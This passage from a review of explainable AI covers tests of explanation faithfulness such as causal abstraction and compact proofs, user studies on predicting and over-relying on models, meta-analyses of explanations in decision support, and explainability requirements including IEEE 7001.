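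Nobody tested the account on an audience. Its intended readers are academics with experience of predictive models, and Merry and colleagues count readers' acceptance of the paper as evidence that the method works. The AI tool Perplexity drafted the account in about 15 minutes, and they spent about two hours refining it. They write that they then checked every claim, but the paper has an unfilled placeholder for the number of hours this took. They argue, reasonably, that it doesn't matter who drafts an explanation if people verify it, but their own verification missed errors.

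Sovrano and Vitali's "degree of explainability" score also measures completeness, using a list of basic questions instead of the graph. It needs no users and gives the same result every time, but someone has to choose which aspects of the system the questions cover. The score doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, so it would not have caught the wrong figure for ex-smokers.

### Comparing the explanation with the model

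The simplest test of faithfulness applies to stand-in models and measures *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the stand-in gives the same output as the original. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests of feature-importance methods in which the best only approached 85% agreement with the black box. Whether that is good depends on the data. If a lender accepts 85% of applicants, the rule "accept everyone" also has a fidelity of 85%. Sullivan also cites researchers who got SHAP and LIME to produce explanations that hid the most important feature.

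Another test is to remove or alter an input listed as important in the explanation and see whether the output changes. This can give the wrong answer when a decision has more than one cause. The lender in an earlier section refuses anyone with a recent default, and anyone with both high debt and low income. An applicant with all three would still be refused if only one of them changed, so testing one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered.

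*Causal abstraction* is used to test explanations of the steps between input and output. It tests whether the network follows a certain algorithm and whether a particular part of the network stores a particular intermediate result. Researchers replace the contents of that part with what it held for a different input, and check whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is correct.

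Suppose a small network carries out the lender's rule. One internal unit calculates h = max(0, B + C − 1), where B and C are 1 if the applicant has high debt or low income and 0 otherwise. The network refuses if A + h is at least 1. Here are two explanations of it:

| | What h stores | How the network then decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Unaffordable" | Whether the applicant has both high debt and low income | Refuse if there is a default or h is 1 |
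| "Debt only" | Whether the applicant has high debt | Refuse if there is a default, or if h is 1 and income is low |

Both explanations give the right decision for all eight possible applicants, so both have a fidelity of 100%. If we take an applicant with none of the three problems and replace her h with the h of somebody who has high debt and a low income, it changes from 0 to 1 and the network refuses her. "Unaffordable" predicts this refusal, but "Debt only" predicts that the network will still accept her, because her income is good.

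Eight applicants can receive a value and eight can donate one, so there are 64 possible swaps. "Unaffordable" predicts all 64 results, and "debt only" predicts 56, or 87.5%. Researchers call this share the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. "Debt only" is false, but it would pass a test that required 85%. Its score is high mainly because half of the recipients have a default, and the network refuses them whatever h is.

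### When incompatible explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether only one explanation passes such tests. They used networks small enough to let them check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

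They first searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when researchers remove everything else, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to read every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit that fit the units' behaviour. For example, if a unit outputs 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of its inputs are on, a researcher can call it OR by counting 1 and 2 as "true", or AND by counting only 2.

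They also worked in the reverse direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each would pass the swapping test. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

Larger networks allowed even more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. No network had just one circuit reading. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

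These totals exaggerate the conflict. A circuit didn't have to be as small as possible, so some of the 85 may be other circuits with unnecessary parts added. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, although a network might do the same calculation twice. But hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit are harder to dismiss, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one.

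An engineer may not mind if several explanations pass the same tests, because any explanation that lets the engineer predict and control the network may be good enough. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Having several explanations matters more when a lender must account for its decisions, because the lender could choose whichever passing explanation looks best.

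The swapping test has a further weakness when the information is spread over many units. Researchers then translate the network's internal state into new coordinates with an *alignment map*, swap one coordinate, and translate the result back. They usually allow only linear maps, which are roughly rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task. The proof relies on technical assumptions, chiefly that every layer's internal state preserves all the information about the input.

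Roughly, this works because a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from the internal state, compute the algorithm's answer, and write back a state that makes the network give that answer. The map is then doing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. With a powerful map, the algorithm they tested reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. These models were untrained, so they could not have learned the algorithm.

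Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their scores rose as a model learned the task and came close to 100% only once it was fully trained. But they are the right choice only if networks store information linearly, and other researchers have found concepts that don't fit that pattern. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the power of a map against its score. They found, however, that the powerful maps failed on names not in their training data. So anyone who uses the test should at least try the map on new kinds of input. They should also run the same procedure on an untrained network, because a pass by the trained network means very little if the untrained one passes too.

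### Short proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure understanding by what it allows people to prove. Anyone can establish a model's accuracy by trying every input, but someone who understands how the model works should be able to guarantee a good accuracy with much less calculation.

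The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it gives a number that is one smaller, and then copies the number with the most weight. The researchers use parts of this explanation to reduce the number of cases their proofs must check. For example, if the network is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, its structure guarantees that it is right on many others. Where the explanation does not cover something, they have to assume the worst case.

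| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use all of it | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows roughly how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions hold. More understanding made the proofs shorter but weakened the guarantee, because the explanation was only approximately true. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the simplification more closely. The method therefore tests faithfulness and simplicity together, and a researcher can't pass the test by inventing a complicated map, because checking it would lengthen the proof.

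A weak guarantee is harder to interpret because it may reflect a clumsy proof. Omitting one algebraic trick lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 70.2% to 34.9% without shortening the proof. Small unexplained errors also accumulate when a proof assumes the worst about each of them. Two of the strategies that Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy for networks that were almost always right. The researchers expect such errors to be a serious obstacle in larger models. Their networks had a single layer, and the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about how the networks work.

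*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations, regardless of how researchers found them, and cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. The method needs an exact definition of good performance. Such a definition is easy to write for "output the largest number", but a lender would first have to define a good loan decision.

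### Where researchers set the cut-off

Hardly anyone in this work chooses a cut-off by asking what harm a worse explanation would do. Merry and colleagues require complete coverage because nobody knows in advance which part is safe to leave unexplained. Méloux and colleagues count only perfect scores, which suits their aim of testing whether even the strictest pass mark leaves only one explanation. In their larger set of experiments, they also considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, the lowest figure that kept the search manageable. Gross and colleagues set no cut-off and report the trade-off between length and guarantee.

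Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use the phrase "faithful enough", modelled on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's "true enough". On this view, whether a representation is acceptable depends on the argument or theory that uses it. This is a sensible way to think about cut-offs, but nobody can set a number this way without first describing the use.

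### Explanations that are false but useful

Rudin argued that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Sullivan replies that falsehood is not the problem in itself, because scientists often use *idealisations*, models that deliberately distort the facts. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no difference, and ignoring them makes it easier to see how pressure, volume and temperature are related.

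Other distortions are harmful. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, but it allowed nitrogen from farms to spread much further. It therefore overestimated farms' share of the pollution, and the five-kilometre limit was later dropped. According to the theory Sullivan applies, a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

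*Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that methods such as LIME work much like idealised scientific models and can give people a high degree of understanding. Sullivan, however, finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail as idealisations. Physicists can check the ideal gas law by adding correction terms and seeing that they hardly matter at low pressure, and an explanation of a credit model needs a similar check.

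For example, an explanation that ignores the single point for credit lines would give the borrower with 16 points on the five-line credit card a score of 15. Her predicted risk would be the same and she would still face review, so the omission is a good idealisation for explaining today's decision. But if she pays off her balance, that point keeps her above the cut-off, so the same omission is a bad idealisation for telling her how to avoid another review.

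Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends approximate explanations in science on similar grounds, provided that researchers state their limits and test them. He calls this "bounded factivity". He notes that people trust human experts with a good record, even though experts often reconstruct their reasons afterwards. But a good record is a stronger reason to trust an expert's predictions than to believe the reconstruction, which is what a refused applicant has to rely on. Oh also limits his defence to methods that do better than random attribution, which excludes some popular methods for some tasks.

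Even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would describe only the model. Oh and Jin argue that accuracy shows that the predictions match events, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model, but neither shows that the model works the way the world does. For example, PREDICT gives women who take blood-pressure drugs a hazard 1.4 times as high as women who don't, other things being equal. An explanation that reports this is faithful to the model, but it doesn't mean that the drugs cause heart disease. Merry and colleagues explain that doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at higher risk, which is medical knowledge that can't be worked out from the model's formula.

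*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, warns that users may find explanations opaque or arbitrary even when researchers have formally shown them to be faithful. None of the tests on the model would detect this problem.

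## How can one tell whether people have understood?

A safer way to find out whether people understand an explanation is to treat understanding as an ability and give them a task that requires using the explanation. Asking them is easiest, but they may be enthusiastic about an explanation they have misunderstood.

For example, somebody who understands the five-line credit card can predict that the borrower from the first section will score 16, and can predict the effect of a change, such as clearing the balance. She can also spot a likely mistake, such as the large drop in risk for closing two credit lines. The borrower herself can contest the decision. If the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name, she can show that she should score 7, too low for the lender to flag her.

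Researchers call the ability to predict a model's output *simulatability*. Unlike Lipton, they don't require the person to work through the model's own calculation. In *forward simulation*, people predict the output for a new case. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see a case and its output, then predict the output for an altered version of the case. What Sokol and Flach call functional understanding, such as knowing that a switch turns on a light, is enough for both. Structural understanding, such as knowing how the circuit works, also helps with other circuits.

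### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who does what | Example for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task, or part of it | Loan officers decide on applications, and the lender counts their mistakes |
| Human-grounded | People, often lay people, do a simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's decisions about invented applicants |
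| Functionally grounded | A program measures a proxy, without any people | A program counts the lines on the card |

An application-grounded test gives the strongest evidence because it measures whether the explanation serves its purpose. But it is expensive, and the result may not carry over to other users or tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation with one a person wrote, to see how much it could be improved.

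A human-grounded test is cheaper and can support more general claims, for example about which kinds of explanation people grasp under time pressure, but it can't show that loan officers will make better decisions. A functionally grounded test supports a claim about understanding only if experiments with people have already shown that the proxy correlates with understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept such tests when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

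Few people who use explanation methods test them on anyone. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents had compared their explanations with expert knowledge, but only four had run a user study.

### Which explanations help people predict a model

Tests that ask people to predict a model's output are easy to get wrong, because the explanation of a case can reveal the answer for that case. LIME, for example, displays its estimate of the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another.

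The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and made the predictions again. The networks were wrong on half the cases in this test, so students could not do well by guessing the true answer. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the outputs for altered cases, first without and then with explanations of the originals.

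Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods. LIME fits a weighted sum around one case, and Anchor finds a rule that nearly guarantees the output. Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of changes that reverses the output. Composite combines all four. The students' initial accuracy was 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on records. The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error, and the students' ratings of the explanations for records.

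| Method | Gain on reviews | Gain on records | Rating for records (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 5.1 |

Only LIME on records clearly helped. When Hase and Bansal instead grouped the same answers by type of test, Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6. That makes two clear gains in 20 comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance if no method worked. The margins of error are also so wide that the other methods may have helped without a detectable effect. Nobody did the second round without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gain, although the many results near zero suggest practice didn't matter much.

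A correct explanation may not help, as one failure shows. For a positive review, Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as enough to produce the network's output. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, so Anchor's rule no longer applied, and the output became negative. The sufficient reasons in the lending example have the same limit.

The students' ratings were a poor guide to how much they learned. On records, they rated Composite almost as highly as LIME, but it hardly improved their predictions. On reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so ratings may be unrelated to learning.

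Some researchers replace the people in such tests with a language model, which is much cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. If the simulator can predict the output from the input alone, a high score doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

### A model that people can predict but don't correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it is wrong. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions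 for nearly all the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. A comparison group had no model. Everyone else first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

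The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen because the formula would overprice it. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

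In the third experiment, people wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and that guessing the model's price had shifted their own estimates towards it. In the fourth experiment, they dropped the guessing and warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when they got no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned.

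So a visible formula can make mistakes harder to notice, but a simple change to the procedure can prevent this. The experiments used one kind of model and lay people who judged one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves could tell from the formula's large weight on bathrooms which apartments it would overprice. Someone who has time to read a formula and is looking for faults may benefit from it much more than someone working through many cases.

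### When prediction and preference mislead

Even as an easy way to choose between explanations, prediction can mislead a lender. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found this problem in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

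In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions, and they trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In another, people did the real task of making the decision themselves with the AI's advice. They trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar meals. A company that surveyed its users after the real task would therefore have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors.

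Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task makes people attend to an explanation that they might ignore at work. People must study the AI's reasons to predict what it will do, but they can decide about a meal by looking at the plate. A good prediction score may therefore show what people can learn from an explanation when they have to read it, which is more than they will learn if they ignore it.

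### Whether explanations improve decisions

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compare people who get AI advice and explanations with people who get only the advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of decisions with right and wrong answers, leaving out studies in which people predicted the model's output. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the gain is less than one point. AI advice and explanations together improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

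Even the small gain is doubtful. The gain was 0.05, which is compatible with zero, in the studies that Haag judged to have a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The kind of explanation made no clear difference. These averages cover very different tasks, so explanations may help a good deal in some settings and do harm in others.

Feedback may be one reason for the variation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to the better of the two alone. When people had explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11). When they also learned the right answer after each case, it did better by 0.30, though the interval from −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero.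 This is consistent with Haag's result, because an explanation can slightly improve people's use of advice and still leave them worse than the AI alone.

People plausibly need feedback to learn which explanations to distrust, but none of the 74 studies varied the feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Feedback would also be hard to provide in lending. A loan officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower fell behind, and never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

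People can also become more accurate without understanding more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Explanations improved people's accuracy by making them agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who would be right 55% of the time alone could gain 20 percentage points by copying every answer.

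Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether these verdicts agreed or not, which meant that agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. People still followed the AI more when they saw the verdicts agree, and seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and explanations may both reduce and increase it. In a 2026 experiment with 200 people, described in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied cases where people dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which in itself was associated with fewer such mistakes. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the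 result, and both were associated with more mistakes. Only the explanations were assigned at random, so the roles of perceived competence and responsibility are less certain.

The effect may also depend on the user. Cau and Spano (2025) studied cases in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Explanations of individual decisions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among people who do. If this holds up, an average over all users could hide a benefit to one group and harm to another.

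### What a pass mark would have to state

The bank's rule from an earlier section requires that nine in ten new loan officers be able to work out an applicant's score within five minutes. It specifies an audience, a task and a time limit, but it doesn't require better decisions. A pass mark for an explanation also needs a baseline, which is how well similar people do without it. In a test of decisions, the baseline group should still see the model's output, because otherwise the benefit of seeing the output would be attributed to the explanation. The pass mark must also state how large the gain over the baseline must be and how certain that gain must be.

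Suppose a lender randomly divides 100 loan officers into two groups of 50, and only one group studies explanations of a model's decisions. Both groups then predict the model's decisions on the same 20 new applications, half of which the model refuses. The group without explanations gets 60% right and the group with them gets 75%. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 10 to 20 points. With eight officers in each group, it would run from about 2 to 28. A rule that requires a gain of at least ten points should therefore state whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval has to reach ten. The lender should also allow for chance in its choice of applications, as Hase and Bansal did by resampling both people and cases.

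The average may conceal a loss. Suppose the model is right about 16 ordinary applications and wrong about four unusual ones:

| Average number of correct predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary applications | 10 | 14 |
| 4 unusual applications | 2 | 1 |
| All 20 | 12 (60%) | 15 (75%) |

Whether 75% is enough for a loan officer depends on her job. If she advises people on whether to apply, she needs to predict the model's decisions, and one applicant in four will still get the wrong advice. If she reviews the model's decisions, she can already see them and needs to know when to overrule them. The table doesn't show whether she will know. If she expected a refusal and sees an approval, she may look at the file again, so a wrong prediction could even help her catch a mistake. To find out whether the explanation helps, the lender would have to count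 how many wrong decisions and how many correct ones officers overrule with and without it.

For an auditor, a score of 75% shows very little, because she can run the model on as many applications as she likes and doesn't need to predict its decisions. She needs to find faults, such as a rule that penalises one postcode. A suitable test would be to plant known faults in copies of the model, then count the faults auditors find and the false alarms they raise, with and without the explanation. An explanation that covers only ordinary applications could raise the officers' score to 75% but leave out the fault the auditor is looking for.

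## How do engineers and standards bodies turn the word into requirements?

The loan officer, the auditor and the refused applicant need different explanations, so an engineer told that "the system shall be explainable" does not yet know what to build. Engineers have the same difficulty with "usable" and "secure". They call such demands *non-functional requirements* because they concern how well software works rather than what it does. Engineers usually replace the word with narrower statements that somebody can test.

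The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context. A bank could fill in these details by replacing "the app shall be usable" with "at least 18 of 20 customers over 65 who have never used the app shall pay a bill within three minutes without help". This requirement doesn't define "usable", and it leaves out satisfaction, but the team can test whether the app meets it and, if not, see where the customers got stuck.

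### Definitions with blanks to fill in

Requirements engineers have written definitions of explainability with blanks to fill in, and Leue and colleagues compare several of them. Köhl and colleagues call a system explainable if some means can produce information that makes any representative of a target group G understand a thing X, with respect to an aspect Y, in a context C. Chazette's definition of an explanation is weaker, because the information only has to contribute to the person's understanding.

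The difference matters in cases like the previous section's invented trial, where explanations raised loan officers' correct predictions from 60% to 75%. The explanations contributed to the officers' understanding, but this improvement hardly shows that a typical officer understands the model. Leue and colleagues' definition requires "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to understanding, but it doesn't specify how large the contribution must be. They also concede that complete correctness is a problem for models of a system's surroundings, because such models always simplify.

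Explainability can conflict with other requirements. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) summarises a literature review by Chazette and colleagues, which found that explanations can make software easier to learn and understand but can harm its performance and security and make it more expensive to develop. For example, a lender that publishes every cut-off helps fraudsters as well as honest applicants. According to *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), Köhl and colleagues proposed putting explainability in a diagram with the other non-functional requirements so that engineers can reduce such conflicts.

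*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that Langer and colleagues separate the *substantial* side of a person's wish from its *epistemic* side. A loan applicant who wants fair treatment wants the lender to be fair (the substantial side) and wants to be able to tell whether it is (the epistemic side). An explanation can directly provide only the epistemic side.

### Choosing the kind of explanation

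Sheh and Monteath's *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2018) sorts explanations along three dimensions so that engineers can match the explanations an application needs with those a technique can provide. The paper predates today's large language models.

*Source* is where the explanation comes from. An introspective explanation uses the process that made the decision, while a post-hoc rationalisation is based on observing that process from outside. *Depth* is how far back the explanation traces the decision. An attribute explanation covers how the model used the input, and a model explanation also covers how the training data led to that use. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, its operators need a model explanation to work out where else it will make the same mistake. *Scope* is whether the explanation justifies particular decisions or teaches people how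 the system behaves in general.

For a household robot that has surprised its owner, Sheh and Monteath think a plausible rationalisation is good enough, and perhaps better than the truth if the owner is more likely to accept it. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they want introspective explanations. They also warn against choosing a technique by its reputation. A decision tree that learns the boundary y = x, for example, breaks the line into many if-then rules, which are as uninformative to a person as a neural network's weights.

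The three dimensions narrow the choice of technique, but a team can't test a product against them. Sheh and Monteath leave the metrics to future work.

### One requirement written out

Consider again the lender that refuses anyone with a recent default, and anyone with both high debt and low income. It might replace "the system shall be explainable" with this:

| Part | What the lender specifies |
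|---|---|
| Audience | Refused applicants with no training in finance |
| Question | "What would have had to be different for you to accept me?" |
| Content | Every smallest combination of changes that would reverse the refusal |
| Timing | In the same message as the refusal |
| Test of truth | A program tries every change to each of the five profiles that the lender refuses, and the messages must match the results |
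| Test of understanding | Fifty recent applicants read a message and then judge whether the lender would accept four altered applications; at least 40 must get all four right |

By guessing, only about three of the 50 people would get all four answers right, so 40 is a demanding pass mark.

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist for such statements in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. They collected candidate properties of a good requirement from published research and three interviews, had 20 practitioners rate them, and kept ten. For example, a requirement should be *verifiable*, with measurable criteria. It should be *complete*, stating who or what acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what should result. It should also be *singular*, covering only one thing, so the lender should split the table into several requirements.

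The practitioners often chose correctness as one of the five most important properties, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out of the ten. Nobody can tell from the wording of a requirement whether it matches what people need. A requirement could therefore have all ten properties and still demand the wrong explanation.

Obaidi and colleagues built the checklist into a writing tool based on a language model. Six practitioners took an average of 85 seconds to write a requirement with it and 111 seconds without it, and 18 developers saw no significant difference in quality. One of the worst requirements was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". This was still vague because it didn't specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check them.

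The lender's version is testable, but it covers much less than "explainable" did. It leaves out why the lender cares about old defaults and whether its cut-off for high debt is reasonable. The lender can pass even if ten of the 50 applicants misunderstand the message. Once the requirement is in a contract, the supplier doesn't have to answer any other question. The content line works only because the model is tiny, and nobody could check it for a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

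### IEEE 7001 and its levels

A standard has to work for products its drafters have never seen, so it can't go into this much detail. The most ambitious attempt is IEEE 7001, which covers all autonomous systems, from care robots to credit scoring. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published it in March 2022 and offers it for free. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier draft.

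The standard treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access. It names five groups of people who need transparency: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes the user levels below from a slightly later draft. The investigator levels are from Winfield and colleagues' abbreviated version for robots.

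| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on general principles and scenarios, such as a manual | A recording of the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system just did | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions |
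| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what it does in a given situation | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for visualising the log |

For the public, level 1 means the system identifies itself as a machine, and level 2 adds information about its sensors and the data it stores. For certifiers, level 1 means documents on how the maker tested the system, and higher levels can include a simulation, or the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests. For lawyers, level 1 means certified quality management, and higher levels add an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and full audit trails.

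A system moves up a level when its maker adds the feature that level describes. An assessor only decides whether the feature is demonstrably present. The levels for investigators are cumulative, but those for users are not, so a maker may skip the manual and provide only the interactive guide. A higher level for users therefore means a different kind of help, not necessarily better help. For example, a robot with an excellent manual is at level 1, while one that gives curt answers to "why did you do that?" is at level 3.

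Winfield and colleagues illustrate the standard with two invented products. One is RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear that they assess as if it already existed. The other is a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, which a company called nextVac is still specifying.

| Group | RoboTED has | nextVac's cleaner must have |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
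| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

RoboTED gets level 2 for investigators only because the example assumes that its maker followed an earlier risk assessment and added a data recorder. Winfield and colleagues also see value in asking why a maker leaves out the higher levels. The company nextVac, for example, decides that users don't need answers to "why?" and "what if?", because its cleaner has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds.

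A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues say it would be misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for every group. They recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment. The standard has a pass-fail test for each level, but the maker or buyer decides which level is enough.

### What a level certifies

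Meeting a level shows that a maker has provided information, not that anyone has understood it. The standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest and "meaningful to the stakeholder", but the test for each level is whether the feature exists. RoboTED passes level 1 for users because parents get a manual that explains, among other things, the risk that a child will come to believe the toy cares for them. The assessment doesn't include asking parents what they learned from it.

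Even the test for presence can be hard to apply. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or build such systems and showed each person one of the first three user levels and a scenario from the standard about credit scoring or content moderation. Four found the level appropriate, 11 only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. One software engineer couldn't say whether he would have met level 1, because "accessible information" depends on who the users are and what they need to know. His objection is sound regardless of the sample, but the figures are weak evidence about the whole industry because most interviewees came from small European companies, and each judged only one level.

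Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) also point out in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* that the assessment doesn't cover how to check whether a system's answers match its real reasons. One of the standard's own examples is a medical diagnosis system that must answer doctors' "why?" and "what if?" questions. The gap matters more now than in 2021, when Winfield and colleagues thought that levels 3 and 4 went beyond the state of the art in robotics, because a language model can now answer both kinds of question fluently, whether or not the answers are true.

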